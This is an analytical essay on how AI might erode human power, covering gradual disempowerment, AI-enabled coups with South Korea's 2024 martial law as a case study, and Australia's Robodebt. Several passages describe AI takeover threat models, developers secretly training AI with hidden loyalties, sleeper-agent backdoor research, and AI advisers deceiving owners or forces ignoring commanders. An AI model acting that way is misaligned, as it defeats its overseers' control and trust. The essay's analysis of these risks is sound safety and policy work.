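People steer institutions on purpose when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose one brand over another. Kulveit and colleagues call this explicit control, or explicit alignment. They suspect it matters less than implicit control, which people have because institutions can't run without them.

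Proponents of the gradual disempowerment argument give the example of coffee. Somebody in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because farmers, shippers and baristas all earn something by supplying it, and the buyer can pay mainly because they also do useful work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and roughly 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, so the economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people. If AI did the work, money would by default stop flowing to workers, and businesses would have less reason to care what workers wanted.

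The state depends on people to pay taxes, apply its rules, and serve as soldiers and police who will follow orders. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this reliance helped make states more responsive to the people they ruled. Even a dictator has to limit the harm he does to the group his guards come from, because they might overthrow him or let someone else do it. Automated security forces would have no family ties to the population, so they would not restrain a ruler in this way.

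The claim about culture, the least familiar of the three, is that ideas might spread without doing people any good, because AI systems can now write, choose and pass them on. Ideas used to need people to spread them, and an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which put a rough limit on the damage. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives an early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies would take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. This is thin evidence, since human fascination made Sydney famous and companies now usually train the character out.

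Kulveit and colleagues say that people underrate implicit control because nobody has seen it disappear. They may well be right, but the lack of precedent also makes their claim hard to check. Oil-rich states probably come closest to a test, and the evidence about them is mixed.

### How a loss in one place spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that one institution can harm another as easily as help it, so people may not be able to rely on the state to rescue them from a bad economy, or on voters to rescue them from a bad state. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking.

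They also argue that fixing one system can put more strain on another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Nobody is poor, but citizens depend on the state for income while the state no longer depends on them for revenue. Their influence over the state then depends on elections. If the government also regulates AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it gains more power over what voters hear. Giving voters more direct power over the state would guard against that, but it would also leave the state more exposed to AI's influence on their beliefs.

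The example of the income payment is persuasive because it doesn't require anybody to behave badly. The general claim is weaker. If the links between institutions are neutral, they can spread repairs as well as harm. Governments did eventually restrict smoking, for example, despite the industry's money. The claim therefore depends on there being a reason to expect more harm than repair, and the paper's reason is that companies, governments and individuals are all tempted to use more AI at the same time.

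### Earlier versions of the argument

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline six years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). He notes that machine learning works by trial and error, which suits goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to make people feel well informed than to inform them. As AI improves, he expects companies, police forces and legislatures to get much better at achieving these measurable substitutes for their real goals. People would correct the worst results for a while, but the corrections would eventually become too complicated to make without AI. He thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for some time.

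In Christiano's account, this happens if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what their users want. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version in which humans as a whole lose influence even if each system does exactly what its owner asked.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, made competition the main cause. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he tells a story about a "production web". Companies buy software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another because they negotiate faster. Soon they can mine, build and generate power without human suppliers. People enjoy very cheap goods, so nobody can prove harm in court. By the time people understand what the companies are doing, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them, and the companies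 use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, then with banks automating themselves to avoid falling behind, and the ending is the same each time. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. He therefore doubts that fixing or shutting down one AI system or company would be enough, and wants to reduce the competitive pressure itself.

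Critics object that competition explains why companies would automate and reinvest, but not why the profits would stop reaching shareholders. A company whose AI was loyal to its owners could automate just as fast and still pay them. Critch's companies fail to do this partly because their real objectives are "opaque networks of parameters" left over from training, which sounds a lot like ordinary misalignment. Defenders answer that loyalty comes in degrees, and that owners in a hurry will accept a little less of it each year. The two sides disagree mostly about how much speed a company would have to give up to keep its AI loyal, since careful owners would survive a small slowdown but go out of business with a large one.

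*Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024), by the research group AI Impacts, is simpler and doesn't depend on institutions. It argues that AI will become much better than humans at making decisions, so people will let it make most decisions where competence matters. AI systems will also be able to take over decisions that nobody gave them. Humans will then lose control of the future, which will turn out badly by human standards. AI Impacts notes the obvious reply that people don't generally seem to lose power by owning software far more competent than they are. A taxi driver whose phone picks the route still decides where to work. But once software drives the taxi, he loses his fares, and nobody has a reason to bargain with him. The reply is stronger against the argument from inferiority than against the argument of Kulveit et al.

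### The pressure to delegate

Firms have several reasons to replace people with AI. An AI system can work all night, and its owner can copy it for the cost of computing. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers must pay social contributions and obey safety rules for human staff but face few equivalent costs for AI. Expecting automation can also speed it up, because people won't spend years learning a skill they expect a machine to have by the time they graduate.

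Losing influence this way does not feel like a loss at first. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the first firms and politicians to adopt AI would succeed, which is why others would copy them. The trouble comes later, when a board goes against its AI's advice and the company's share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy.

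Governments face the same pressure in a harsher form, because a state that refuses to automate might lose a war, while a company risks bankruptcy. A country that kept human judgement in its defence planning could be too slow against one that didn't, and Christiano expects states that hold back to fall behind both economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on competition between states that describes this pressure as "what is effective becomes mandatory". Even voters who disliked military AI might therefore not dare to forbid it. Human refusal has also mattered most in armies. Christiano imagines commanders who give an order one day and find that their automated forces ignore it. That prospect is a good reason for commanders to automate slowly, though perhaps not a sufficient one if they think the enemy is automating quickly.

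The second of this report's four premises is that the work of directing society will pass to AI systems or to the few people who command them. Figures for 2026 support this only in part. The share of American firms using AI, measured by the same Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Large companies have moved faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year before. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

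The flat earnings figure matters because firms are under no competitive pressure to copy a rival that has gained nothing. The figure may be temporary, though, since firms often take years to reorganise around a new technology. A bigger problem is that AI use doesn't measure how much authority firms have given up. A firm gives up some authority when it lets an agent choose its suppliers, but none when it has a chatbot draft its letters. Kulveit and colleagues suggest better measures, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision. The evidence so far shows that AI is taking on work faster than it is gaining authority.

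### Relative and absolute loss

People can lose influence while getting richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They contrast it with absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. Total wages equal output multiplied by labour's share of it, so wages can rise while labour's share falls if output grows fast enough.

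| | At the start | Relative loss | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Wages | 60 | 75 | 45 |
| Profits and other income | 40 | 225 | 255 |

In the middle column, output triples and wages rise by a quarter, from 60 to 75. Most workers would probably be pleased. But the share of income that workers choose how to spend has fallen from 60% to 25%. A business deciding what to build next would now look mainly at what the owners of capital, or their AI systems, wanted, rather than at what workers wanted to buy. With output at 300, wages would fall below their original 60 only if labour's share dropped below 20%.

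Workers could become poorer even in the middle column if AI companies competed with them for land and energy. Suppose that workers at first spent half their wages, or 30, on housing, food and heating. If those prices tripled, the same things would cost 90, more than their entire new wage of 75, and workers couldn't afford them even if entertainment became almost free.

Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do everything. If that is right, workers can infer very little from rising pay about whether they will still have any bargaining power ten years later.

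### Do oil-rich states show what would happen?

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from outside sources, such as oil sales, rather than from taxing its citizens. The usual theory is that such a government needs its people's consent less and can buy the loyalty of the elites and the army. If so, the same might be true of a government that lives on AI profits.

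In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross tested the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, in the Middle East and elsewhere. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but exports such as crops did not. He found some support for three explanations: governments with oil money could tax less and spend more on patronage, they could pay for more repression, and their people were slower to move into the kinds of education and work that tend to accompany demands for democracy.

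Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that comparisons between countries can mislead because an older problem, such as a weak state that never developed other industries, might have left a country both undemocratic and dependent on oil. So they followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on resources. They found no such pattern, and some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

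Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm appears only from about 1980 because foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments nationalised their oil in the 1970s. This explanation is attractive because the theory was always about government revenue, not resources in the ground. It also suggests that the change to watch for with AI is in government revenue. A government whose country has many profitable AI companies is not yet a rentier state, but it becomes more like one as those companies replace workers as its main source of revenue.

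Norway is the best-known exception. It was a democracy with a working tax system decades before anyone found oil there, and it saves most of the state's oil income in a fund that invests abroad. So oil need not destroy self-government where good institutions come first, which is encouraging for today's democracies. But Norway faced a fairly easy version of the test, because oil added to what Norwegians produced without replacing their labor. They kept their jobs, paid high taxes and staffed their own police and army. Even harsh oil monarchies need human officials and guards, whom AI might eventually replace. The oil evidence therefore shows that a government can become less responsive when it stops needing taxpayers, but not that it must, and it doesn't cover governments that no longer need people at all.

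Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine developed this comparison in a 2025 essay series, *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that once AI does most valuable work, governments and companies will lose their reason to invest in people, much as some oil states neglect schooling. They want to prevent AI catastrophes without centralising control, spread AI tools widely so that ordinary people remain economically useful, and strengthen democratic institutions before people's bargaining power falls. The second proposal is the most distinctive because it tries to preserve the state's need for its citizens, whereas a basic income would only compensate them for the loss of that need. Spreading AI tools will not keep people useful for long if AI soon does everything better and more cheaply than a person using AI.

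A tax could at least keep public money coming in. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage surcharge on the price of tokens, the short chunks of text that AI models process and companies already bill for. The country where people use the AI would collect the money, even if the model ran abroad, so poorer countries without data centres would benefit too. To stop AI companies from under-reporting, the cloud companies that run the models would first check the token count from outside. If that failed, they would use a rate based on average use, and as a final step they would inspect the system from within.

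Irwin and colleagues cite the rentier comparison as a reason to pass the tax early, while governments still have to care about citizens. But the tax would make the state depend on AI use for revenue, which is the kind of dependence the comparison warns about. They would also tax only final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment, so a firm that replaced its accountants with AI might owe nothing on the tokens it used. Collecting the tax from consumers would at least give the government some interest in their having money to spend. The proposal looks like a reasonable way to fund public services but a poor way to keep the state answerable to the public.

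### Objections to the argument

Shareholders would still own their companies, and citizens could still vote. In the example above, if workers also owned half of all capital, their total share of income would fall from 80% to 62.5%, a much smaller decline. Elections don't depend on income, so an unemployed majority could tax AI profits as heavily as it liked.

Kulveit and colleagues answer the point about owners with an observation by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison only partly supports their case, because the aristocrats lost to other humans, many of them stayed rich, and their decline took generations. Christiano's answer is more worrying, though it depends on dishonest AI. He suggests that investors could own more and more on paper while their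 advisers tricked them into thinking their money was having an effect.

Voters may also lose influence if politicians come to rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) expects people to keep the vote and other formal powers after losing real power in this way. That is plausible, but the estimate that human capacity would decay past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years deserves little weight, because it comes from Sahoo's own simulation and not from observing any institution.

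A second objection is that honest AI advisers would warn people in time. 80,000 Hours lists this as one reason to think the problem may solve itself. The objection is strong because the gradual disempowerment argument assumes that AI systems mostly do what their users want, and a user about to lose all influence would presumably want to know. A truly loyal automated chief executive, for example, could explain to its board where the company was heading.

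One answer is that people may be unable to tell an honest adviser from a flattering one. AI Impacts quotes Ajeya Cotra, who compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can hold interviews and check references, but a swindler would do well at both. Another answer is that, even if the adviser is honest, the board may already know about the danger and may have told its AI to stop consulting it so often, because companies that pause for meetings lose contracts. Every board might wish the others would slow down. In that case, the warning is useful only if it helps them reach an agreement.

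Much therefore depends on whether people would organise and whether states could cooperate. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that Kulveit and his co-authors leave out resistance almost entirely. In their account, he says, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, and feedback only makes things worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening, argue about it, form movements and change course, possibly long before AI is capable enough to replace them. He cites the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

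This is a fair criticism, since workers and voters have forced changes in technology before. But in Jedlička's main historical example, the development of weapons from muskets to nuclear bombs, rival states kept adopting the new technology. He also doesn't claim that resistance would end well. He thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from how people react to AI's expected arrival, not only from the technology itself.

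Kulveit and colleagues discuss coordination mainly to explain why it is hard. Rules that keep humans in charge give up some of the benefits of AI, and the more benefits they give up, the more tempting they are to evade. If only some countries adopt them, the strongest economies may end up in the countries whose people have lost the most influence. In one of Critch's stories, governments that regulate strictly either relax their rules or lose their relevance, and by the end they could shut down the automated companies only by fighting a civil war. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore expects limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. It also says that people can still intervene, but that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

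The objections about rights and warnings weaken the claim of absolute loss more than the claim of relative loss. Voters who were going hungry would notice and have good reason to use whatever power they had left. But if incomes were rising and public services were good, voters might see no emergency, so a relative loss could become large before anyone organised against it. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios are, and that seems right.

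### Asking the four questions

For much of this process, humans would still make the decisions that bind society, at least formally. A minister would sign the law and a board would approve the merger, but AI systems would increasingly write the options beforehand, predict their effects and recommend one. People could overrule a recommendation, but they would give up some benefit each time, and they would give up more as the AI improved. A government might reject its AI's budget once, but find that rejecting every budget left the country poorer than its neighbours.

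Taking power back later looks much harder. Christiano said in a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, that once people have delegated work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they have no other options, and the system they have built is strong enough to stop them. He added that almost everyone doing anything in the world by then, meaning mostly machines, would not want the change reversed. Obedient AI systems wouldn't resist, but people would still depend on them.

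Power could first concentrate in a few people, who could then lose it too. The companies and officials who adopted AI first would gain much more power. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to then push those people aside, because owners who insisted on making their own decisions would lose to owners who left decisions to AI. If they are wrong about that second step, a small group of humans would remain in charge.

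## A small group taking power with AI: the AI-enabled coup

A small group could also take power deliberately, and much faster. A coup is an illegal seizure of power, usually by soldiers. Plotters have always needed the help of officers to move the troops and officials to keep the ministries running, and they have needed many more people not to resist. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, argue that AI could do the work of these helpers, which would allow a handful of people, or even one person, to seize power in an established democracy.

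Better alignment would not by itself prevent an AI-enabled coup, and it might help the plotters, because they need reliable tools. Davidson and colleagues worry mainly about coups by heads of state, military commanders and the leaders of AI companies.

### Doing without other people's cooperation

Soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd can stall, aim high or go home. AI soldiers loyal to one leader would do none of this, and AI officials with the same loyalty wouldn't leak the leader's plan or obstruct it. A head of state could arrange this fairly openly, because armies already answer to a commander-in-chief and building military robots to obey the president would seem natural. It would be safer to have them obey only the president's lawful orders, but someone has to insist on that before the robots are deployed.

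The robot army might not have to be large if everyone believed it would succeed. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup tend to join whichever side they expect to win, since few of them want to fight their comrades.

A company executive commands no soldiers but might build the AI systems that replace them. Davidson and colleagues describe hidden loyalties, where a developer secretly trains an AI system to serve a particular person while it appears to serve its users. An army could test such a system, find nothing wrong and deploy it, and its officers would then unknowingly help the plotter. Few engineers would need to know about the plot if AI did most of the company's research, and a disloyal system could build the same loyalty into its successors.

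Researchers have trained crude versions of hidden behaviour into AI models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The results were more encouraging in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only converse with the model and had no access to its training data or inner workings. A government that rents AI from a company would be in roughly the same position as the fourth team. Neither experiment involved loyalty to a person, however, and a real plotter would try harder to hide such loyalty.

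Plotters also need expertise, and would normally have to recruit strategists, hackers and weapons designers, any of whom might go to the police. With exclusive access to the strongest AI, a few people could get this expertise without telling anyone, while their opponents had only weaker systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the AI that companies use internally, warns that companies could acquire the kind of intelligence analysis and cyberweapons that states have, without the democratic checks that apply to states. It also describes a scenario without a plot, in which a government comes to depend on advanced AI for critical operations and so loses power to the systems or to the people who control them.

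*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that a small lead in AI could become a large one even if everyone is on the same growth path, provided that growth keeps speeding up. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 19% ahead. If instead the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on, the leader is still 19% ahead after a year, but it has twice its rival's capability after 21 months and almost five times as much after a little over 23. These numbers are invented, and no real process could keep accelerating like this for long. But a short period of acceleration might be enough if the leader acted during those last few months.

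*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also notes that automation could give a foreign enemy a new way to defeat an army, by hacking it and taking control of it instead of destroying it with bombs.

This analysis assumes that governments will give AI the jobs in which human refusal matters. No army today could do without its soldiers, and generals have a selfish reason to be careful about automation, because software loyal to the president could replace them too. But the military competition that drives gradual disempowerment would push governments to automate anyway. Much of the risk of a coup depends on whether governments decide whom the machines should obey before relying on them.

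### South Korea's martial law of December 2024

A recent case, which involved no AI, shows how much help a leader needs even when he holds the highest office. The comparison with AI is only an illustration, because nobody can know how that night would have gone with different soldiers.

At 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television, claiming that the opposition contained "anti-state forces". The decree suspended political activity, including sessions of the National Assembly, which the opposition controlled. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* classes this as an attempted self-coup, in which a sitting leader illegally paralyses other state institutions to consolidate power.

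South Korea's constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demands it. *A Nightmare of Emergency Martial Law in South Korea* (Won, 2024) calls this power a safeguard of the 1987 constitution. To use it, lawmakers had to get at least 151 members into the chamber before the army could clear it. Police blocked the gates, so some lawmakers climbed over the walls. *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence* (Regan, Seo and Bae, 2026) describes how soldiers arrived by helicopter and tried to storm the chamber while citizens, lawmakers and staff barricaded the entrances. At 1:02 a.m., 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law. The soldiers began to leave soon afterwards, and Yoon lifted the decree at 4:30.

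The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office on 4 April 2025. On 19 February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the core of the case "lies in sending the military to the National Assembly". Yoon denies that declaring martial law was an insurrection, and an appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

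### Who could have refused

According to *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* (Won, 2025), Yoon ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of parliament, but the troops did not do it. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command testified that his commander had passed on an order to remove the lawmakers, and that he had told reinforcements not to cross the bridge leading to the Assembly. Another officer in that command delayed clearance for the special forces' helicopters because he couldn't find out what the flight was for. The Constitutional Court later said that the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) calls those who resisted the "hidden heroes" of the crisis.

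Many people obeyed the martial law order. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, sent hundreds of officers to support it, and the Constitutional Court later removed him for trying to keep lawmakers from the chamber (Newsday, 2025). The Korea Times' *Appeals court slashes ex-justice minister's sentence to 9 years* (2026) describes more routine preparations by the justice minister, Park Sung-jae, who had the official responsible for exit bans called in to work and asked the head of the prison service to check how much room the prisons had.

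Long before the declaration, Yoon had needed people to prepare and fly drones into North Korea, and they had done so. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court sentenced him to 23 years for ordering the flights to provoke a response that would justify martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

The last column below is speculation about what might have happened with AI systems loyal to Yoon.

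| Step | What people did | With loyal AI in their place |
|---|---|---|
| Provoke North Korea with drones | Carried it out | Much the same, but fewer people would know |
| Seal off the Assembly | Police mostly obeyed, but many lawmakers got in | Fewer gaps in the cordon |
| Fly in special forces | An officer delayed clearance | No delay |
| Remove lawmakers from the chamber | Commanders and soldiers failed to do it | The vote might never happen |
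| Arrest and hold politicians | Officials prepared, but nobody arrested the party leaders | Arrests could start at once |
| Withdraw after the vote | Troops left | Troops stay if Yoon tells them to |

The soldiers' withdrawal may have been the most important step. The vote gave the Assembly legal authority to end martial law, but it worked because the soldiers accepted the result. If they had answered only to Yoon, the 190 lawmakers would have had the law on their side but little means of enforcing it.

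Yoon had also tried to rely on loyalty. His defence minister and the head of military counterintelligence had both attended his old high school. But a general who is loyal to the president may command colonels and conscripts who are not. Every copy of an AI system could have the same loyalty, whether it was planning the operation or guarding a door.

Human refusal is an unreliable safeguard, however. In May 1980, South Korean troops obeyed orders in Gwangju and killed well over a hundred civilians. The soldiers of 2024 had grown up in a democracy, and many people in Seoul remembered the earlier killings. A well-designed AI system might do better than either generation of soldiers, because a developer could train every copy to refuse to help with a coup.

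But the system would have to recognise one. Yoon was the lawful president, and the constitution does allow martial law. The judges who convicted him reasoned that a declaration can be an insurrection even if it looks like a use of constitutional power. They took 14 months to reach that conclusion, but an AI soldier would have had a couple of hours. It could at least follow a simple rule, such as never using force against a legislature, which would have been enough in Seoul. A plotter who used the courts or the tax office instead would be harder to catch.

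### Has humanity lost its sovereignty under a human dictator?

If an AI-enabled coup succeeds and the AI systems remain perfectly obedient to the dictator, humans keep the final say over AI only in the sense that one person has it.

On a narrow reading, this society has kept its human sovereignty. That reading fits Bales's definition of disenfranchisement, under which a dictator's whims count as human influence, and older theories in which a king could be sovereign. One argument for it is that a human ruler gets old, has friends and children, and can feel shame or change his mind. Human tyrannies have all eventually ended or changed, while a superintelligence that took power might never lose it. Another is that if every tyranny counted as a loss of human sovereignty, the term would not distinguish rule by machines from rule by a human tyrant.

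On the broad reading, sovereignty belongs to people in general, so the coup destroys it. South Korea's constitution places sovereignty in the people, and the Constitutional Court said, in the ruling quoted by The Korea Times (2025), that Yoon had betrayed the trust of "the sovereign citizens of Korea". On this view, a citizen with no vote, no rights and no way to complain has little reason to care whether the ruler is a person or a machine. Pettit's idea of non-domination supports the same conclusion, because a ruler with unchecked power makes people unfree whether that ruler is a human or an AI. A difficulty for this view is that it implies most people in history never had any sovereignty to lose. Supporters can accept this and say that those who do have it should keep it.

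The broad reading better explains why the loss would be grave. Most people who object to AI rule want a say in how they live, and they would have none under the dictator either. The narrow reading is more useful for asking how the loss might end, although the optimism it supports about human rulers needs some caution, because a dictator's death may change little if AI guards keep enforcing his instructions or obey the heir he names.

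Concentration of power always takes self-government away from most people, but it counts as a loss of human sovereignty only on the broad reading. It could still lead to a loss on the narrow reading. A dictator with no human generals or ministers would depend on AI for everything he knew about his country, and he might end up signing whatever it put in front of him.

### Remedies that pull in opposite directions

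How people read the concern matters most when they choose a remedy. One way to reduce the risk of AI takeover is to let only a single, closely guarded project build the most advanced AI. The project would have no domestic rivals pressuring it to hurry, and officials would have only one project to monitor. But whoever controlled it would have exclusive access to the strongest AI in the country, and if that AI were secretly loyal to a person or small group, it could end up in every ministry. If many developers build advanced AI instead, nobody gets a decisive advantage, but many more developers could lose control of a dangerous system, and competition gives all of them less time to be careful.

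Some made-up numbers illustrate how much depends on the details. Suppose each developer has an independent 2% chance of causing a takeover, so twenty developers together have a 33% chance. Suppose also that the chance of a coup is 10% with one project but only 1% with twenty.

| Takeover risk per developer | One project: takeover or coup | Twenty developers: takeover or coup |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | 34% |
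| 0.2% | 10% | 5% |

One project looks much safer in the first row, but twenty developers look safer in the second. Nobody knows the true figures, and the risks from different developers aren't fully independent, because developers copy one another's methods and mistakes. Twenty developers might also help contain one another's failures. Hadshar and Davidson, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), tentatively opposed centralising, largely because of the danger of concentrated power. Someone who holds the narrow reading of sovereignty might prefer the single project even if a coup were fairly likely, because a human would at least remain in charge.

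The conflict is only partial, since a coup could itself lead to an AI takeover. A plotter who replaces the army with AI has to trust the AI completely, and has removed the people who could have stopped it if that trust was misplaced. Both dangers are therefore reasons to be slow to give AI control of weapons.

Davidson and colleagues propose several measures that would work with either one developer or many. Developers would train AI to refuse to help with coups, and outside experts would check it for hidden loyalties. Those checks should also reveal some ordinary misalignment. Several institutions would get access to the strongest systems, so that a president could not have better AI than the legislature and courts meant to restrain him. Armies would buy AI from more than one supplier. These measures would make a secret plot harder, but they would do less to stop a popular leader who has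 the rules changed in public.

### The power that technology companies already have

Some critics think that talk of future coups and superintelligence helps the people building AI. James O'Sullivan, who lectures on English and digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in Noema that it turns questions about corporate accountability, lost jobs and biased software into abstract puzzles about machine minds. He says it also casts AI's builders as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires enormous investment, little regulation and very few decision-makers. He contrasts the imagined victims of superintelligence with an Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm already directs.

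O'Sullivan's evidence from policy is mixed. He points out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour but put its strongest obligations on the largest AI models. That shows what officials focused on. But those obligations fell on the biggest companies, which is odd if the talk mainly serves their interests, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

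In her 2026 book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, the Harvard historian Jill Lepore describes government by machine, which she calls the artificial state and thinks grew up largely by accident over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. In an interview with Chris Hedges, she says that a few men who run huge corporations now want to replace democratic nation states with their own rule. She says the most complete part of the artificial state is the public sphere, where privately owned platforms have, without a coup, taken over much of the space in which citizens argue.

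Lepore traces these men's ideas partly to the technocracy movement of the 1930s, which wanted scientists and engineers to govern without elections. Its leader in Canada, Joshua Haldeman, was Elon Musk's grandfather, but that is weak evidence about Musk's own plans. The platforms are better evidence for her case, since their owners already make rules for public debate that no voter approved.

The two concerns can also support each other. *AI Behind Closed Doors* treats the growing power of AI companies as a safety problem in its own right. A company that already hosts a country's political debate and runs its government's software would have a head start in any coup. Outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and limits on what one company may control would help against both the power companies have now and the power they might gain. Still, legislators have limited time, and a rule that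 only the richest companies can afford to follow would strengthen the companies that O'Sullivan and Lepore worry about. Their criticism therefore applies most strongly to proposals for a single trusted project, and much less to proposals for spreading control.

### The four questions after a coup

As with the imagined dictator and his AI police force, only the leader or a small group would make the decisions that bind society, and only they could overrule the AI, provided it was really loyal to them. If the coup relied on the AI's hidden loyalties, the legislature and the generals would have believed, until they tried, that they could overrule it.

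Taking power back would be harder than after an ordinary coup. Dictators often fall when guards change sides, officials stop working or crowds become too large to shoot. If AIs replaced the guards and officials, the opposition would have nobody to win over, and a ruler who no longer depended on citizens' taxes could ignore a general strike. The people might have to wait for the rulers to quarrel among themselves, or for help from a country that still had its own army.

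A tiny number of people, possibly just one, would hold power. In Seoul, 190 lawmakers, the crowd outside and an unknown number of reluctant soldiers all helped decide how the night ended.

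## Government decisions handed to software: Australia, the Netherlands and Albania

In Seoul, the order to clear parliament had to pass through people who could stall. Software now makes many routine government decisions without such people, or selects whom officials investigate. The software behind two well-known failures, in Australia and the Netherlands, was very simple compared with the AI discussed so far, but people still lost much of their say over decisions that could ruin them.

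The philosopher John Danaher calls government by such systems "algocracy". In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he argues that a public decision is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand the reasons for it. An algorithm that citizens can neither follow nor contest fails this test even if it decides well. The Australian and Dutch systems gave people reason to worry about both legitimacy and accuracy.

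### Robodebt

Australia calculates unemployment benefit by the fortnight, and recipients get less in a fortnight when they earn more, but the tax office's records mostly show annual earnings. When those records didn't seem to match what a recipient had reported, staff used to investigate, often by asking the employer. A scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, which Australians called Robodebt, replaced most of this work with a calculation. The software divided a person's annual earnings by 26 and assumed they had earned that much every fortnight. If they had reported less, the government told them they owed money, and they had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old.

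Suppose someone earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and receives a benefit of A$530 a fortnight for the other half. Suppose also, simplifying the real rules a little, that recipients lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar they earn above A$100 a fortnight. This person earned nothing while on benefit and reported everything correctly, so they owe nothing. But the software averages their annual earnings of A$20,800 to A$800 a fortnight. Earning that much would reduce the benefit by A$350 a fortnight, so the software calculates a debt of A$4,550 over the 13 fortnights on benefit, and the person has to repay about two-thirds of what they received.

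Averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who wrote a report for the later inquiry, explained in The Conversation that many people on benefits don't, especially students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year. The method was therefore least accurate for many of the people the government used it on. Mortgage Business, a trade publication, reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each.

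Government lawyers had warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme then continued despite several inquiries by oversight bodies and numerous rulings against averaging by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and the government didn't challenge them at a higher level, where a ruling would have been public. The government could therefore continue sending letters despite losing individual cases.

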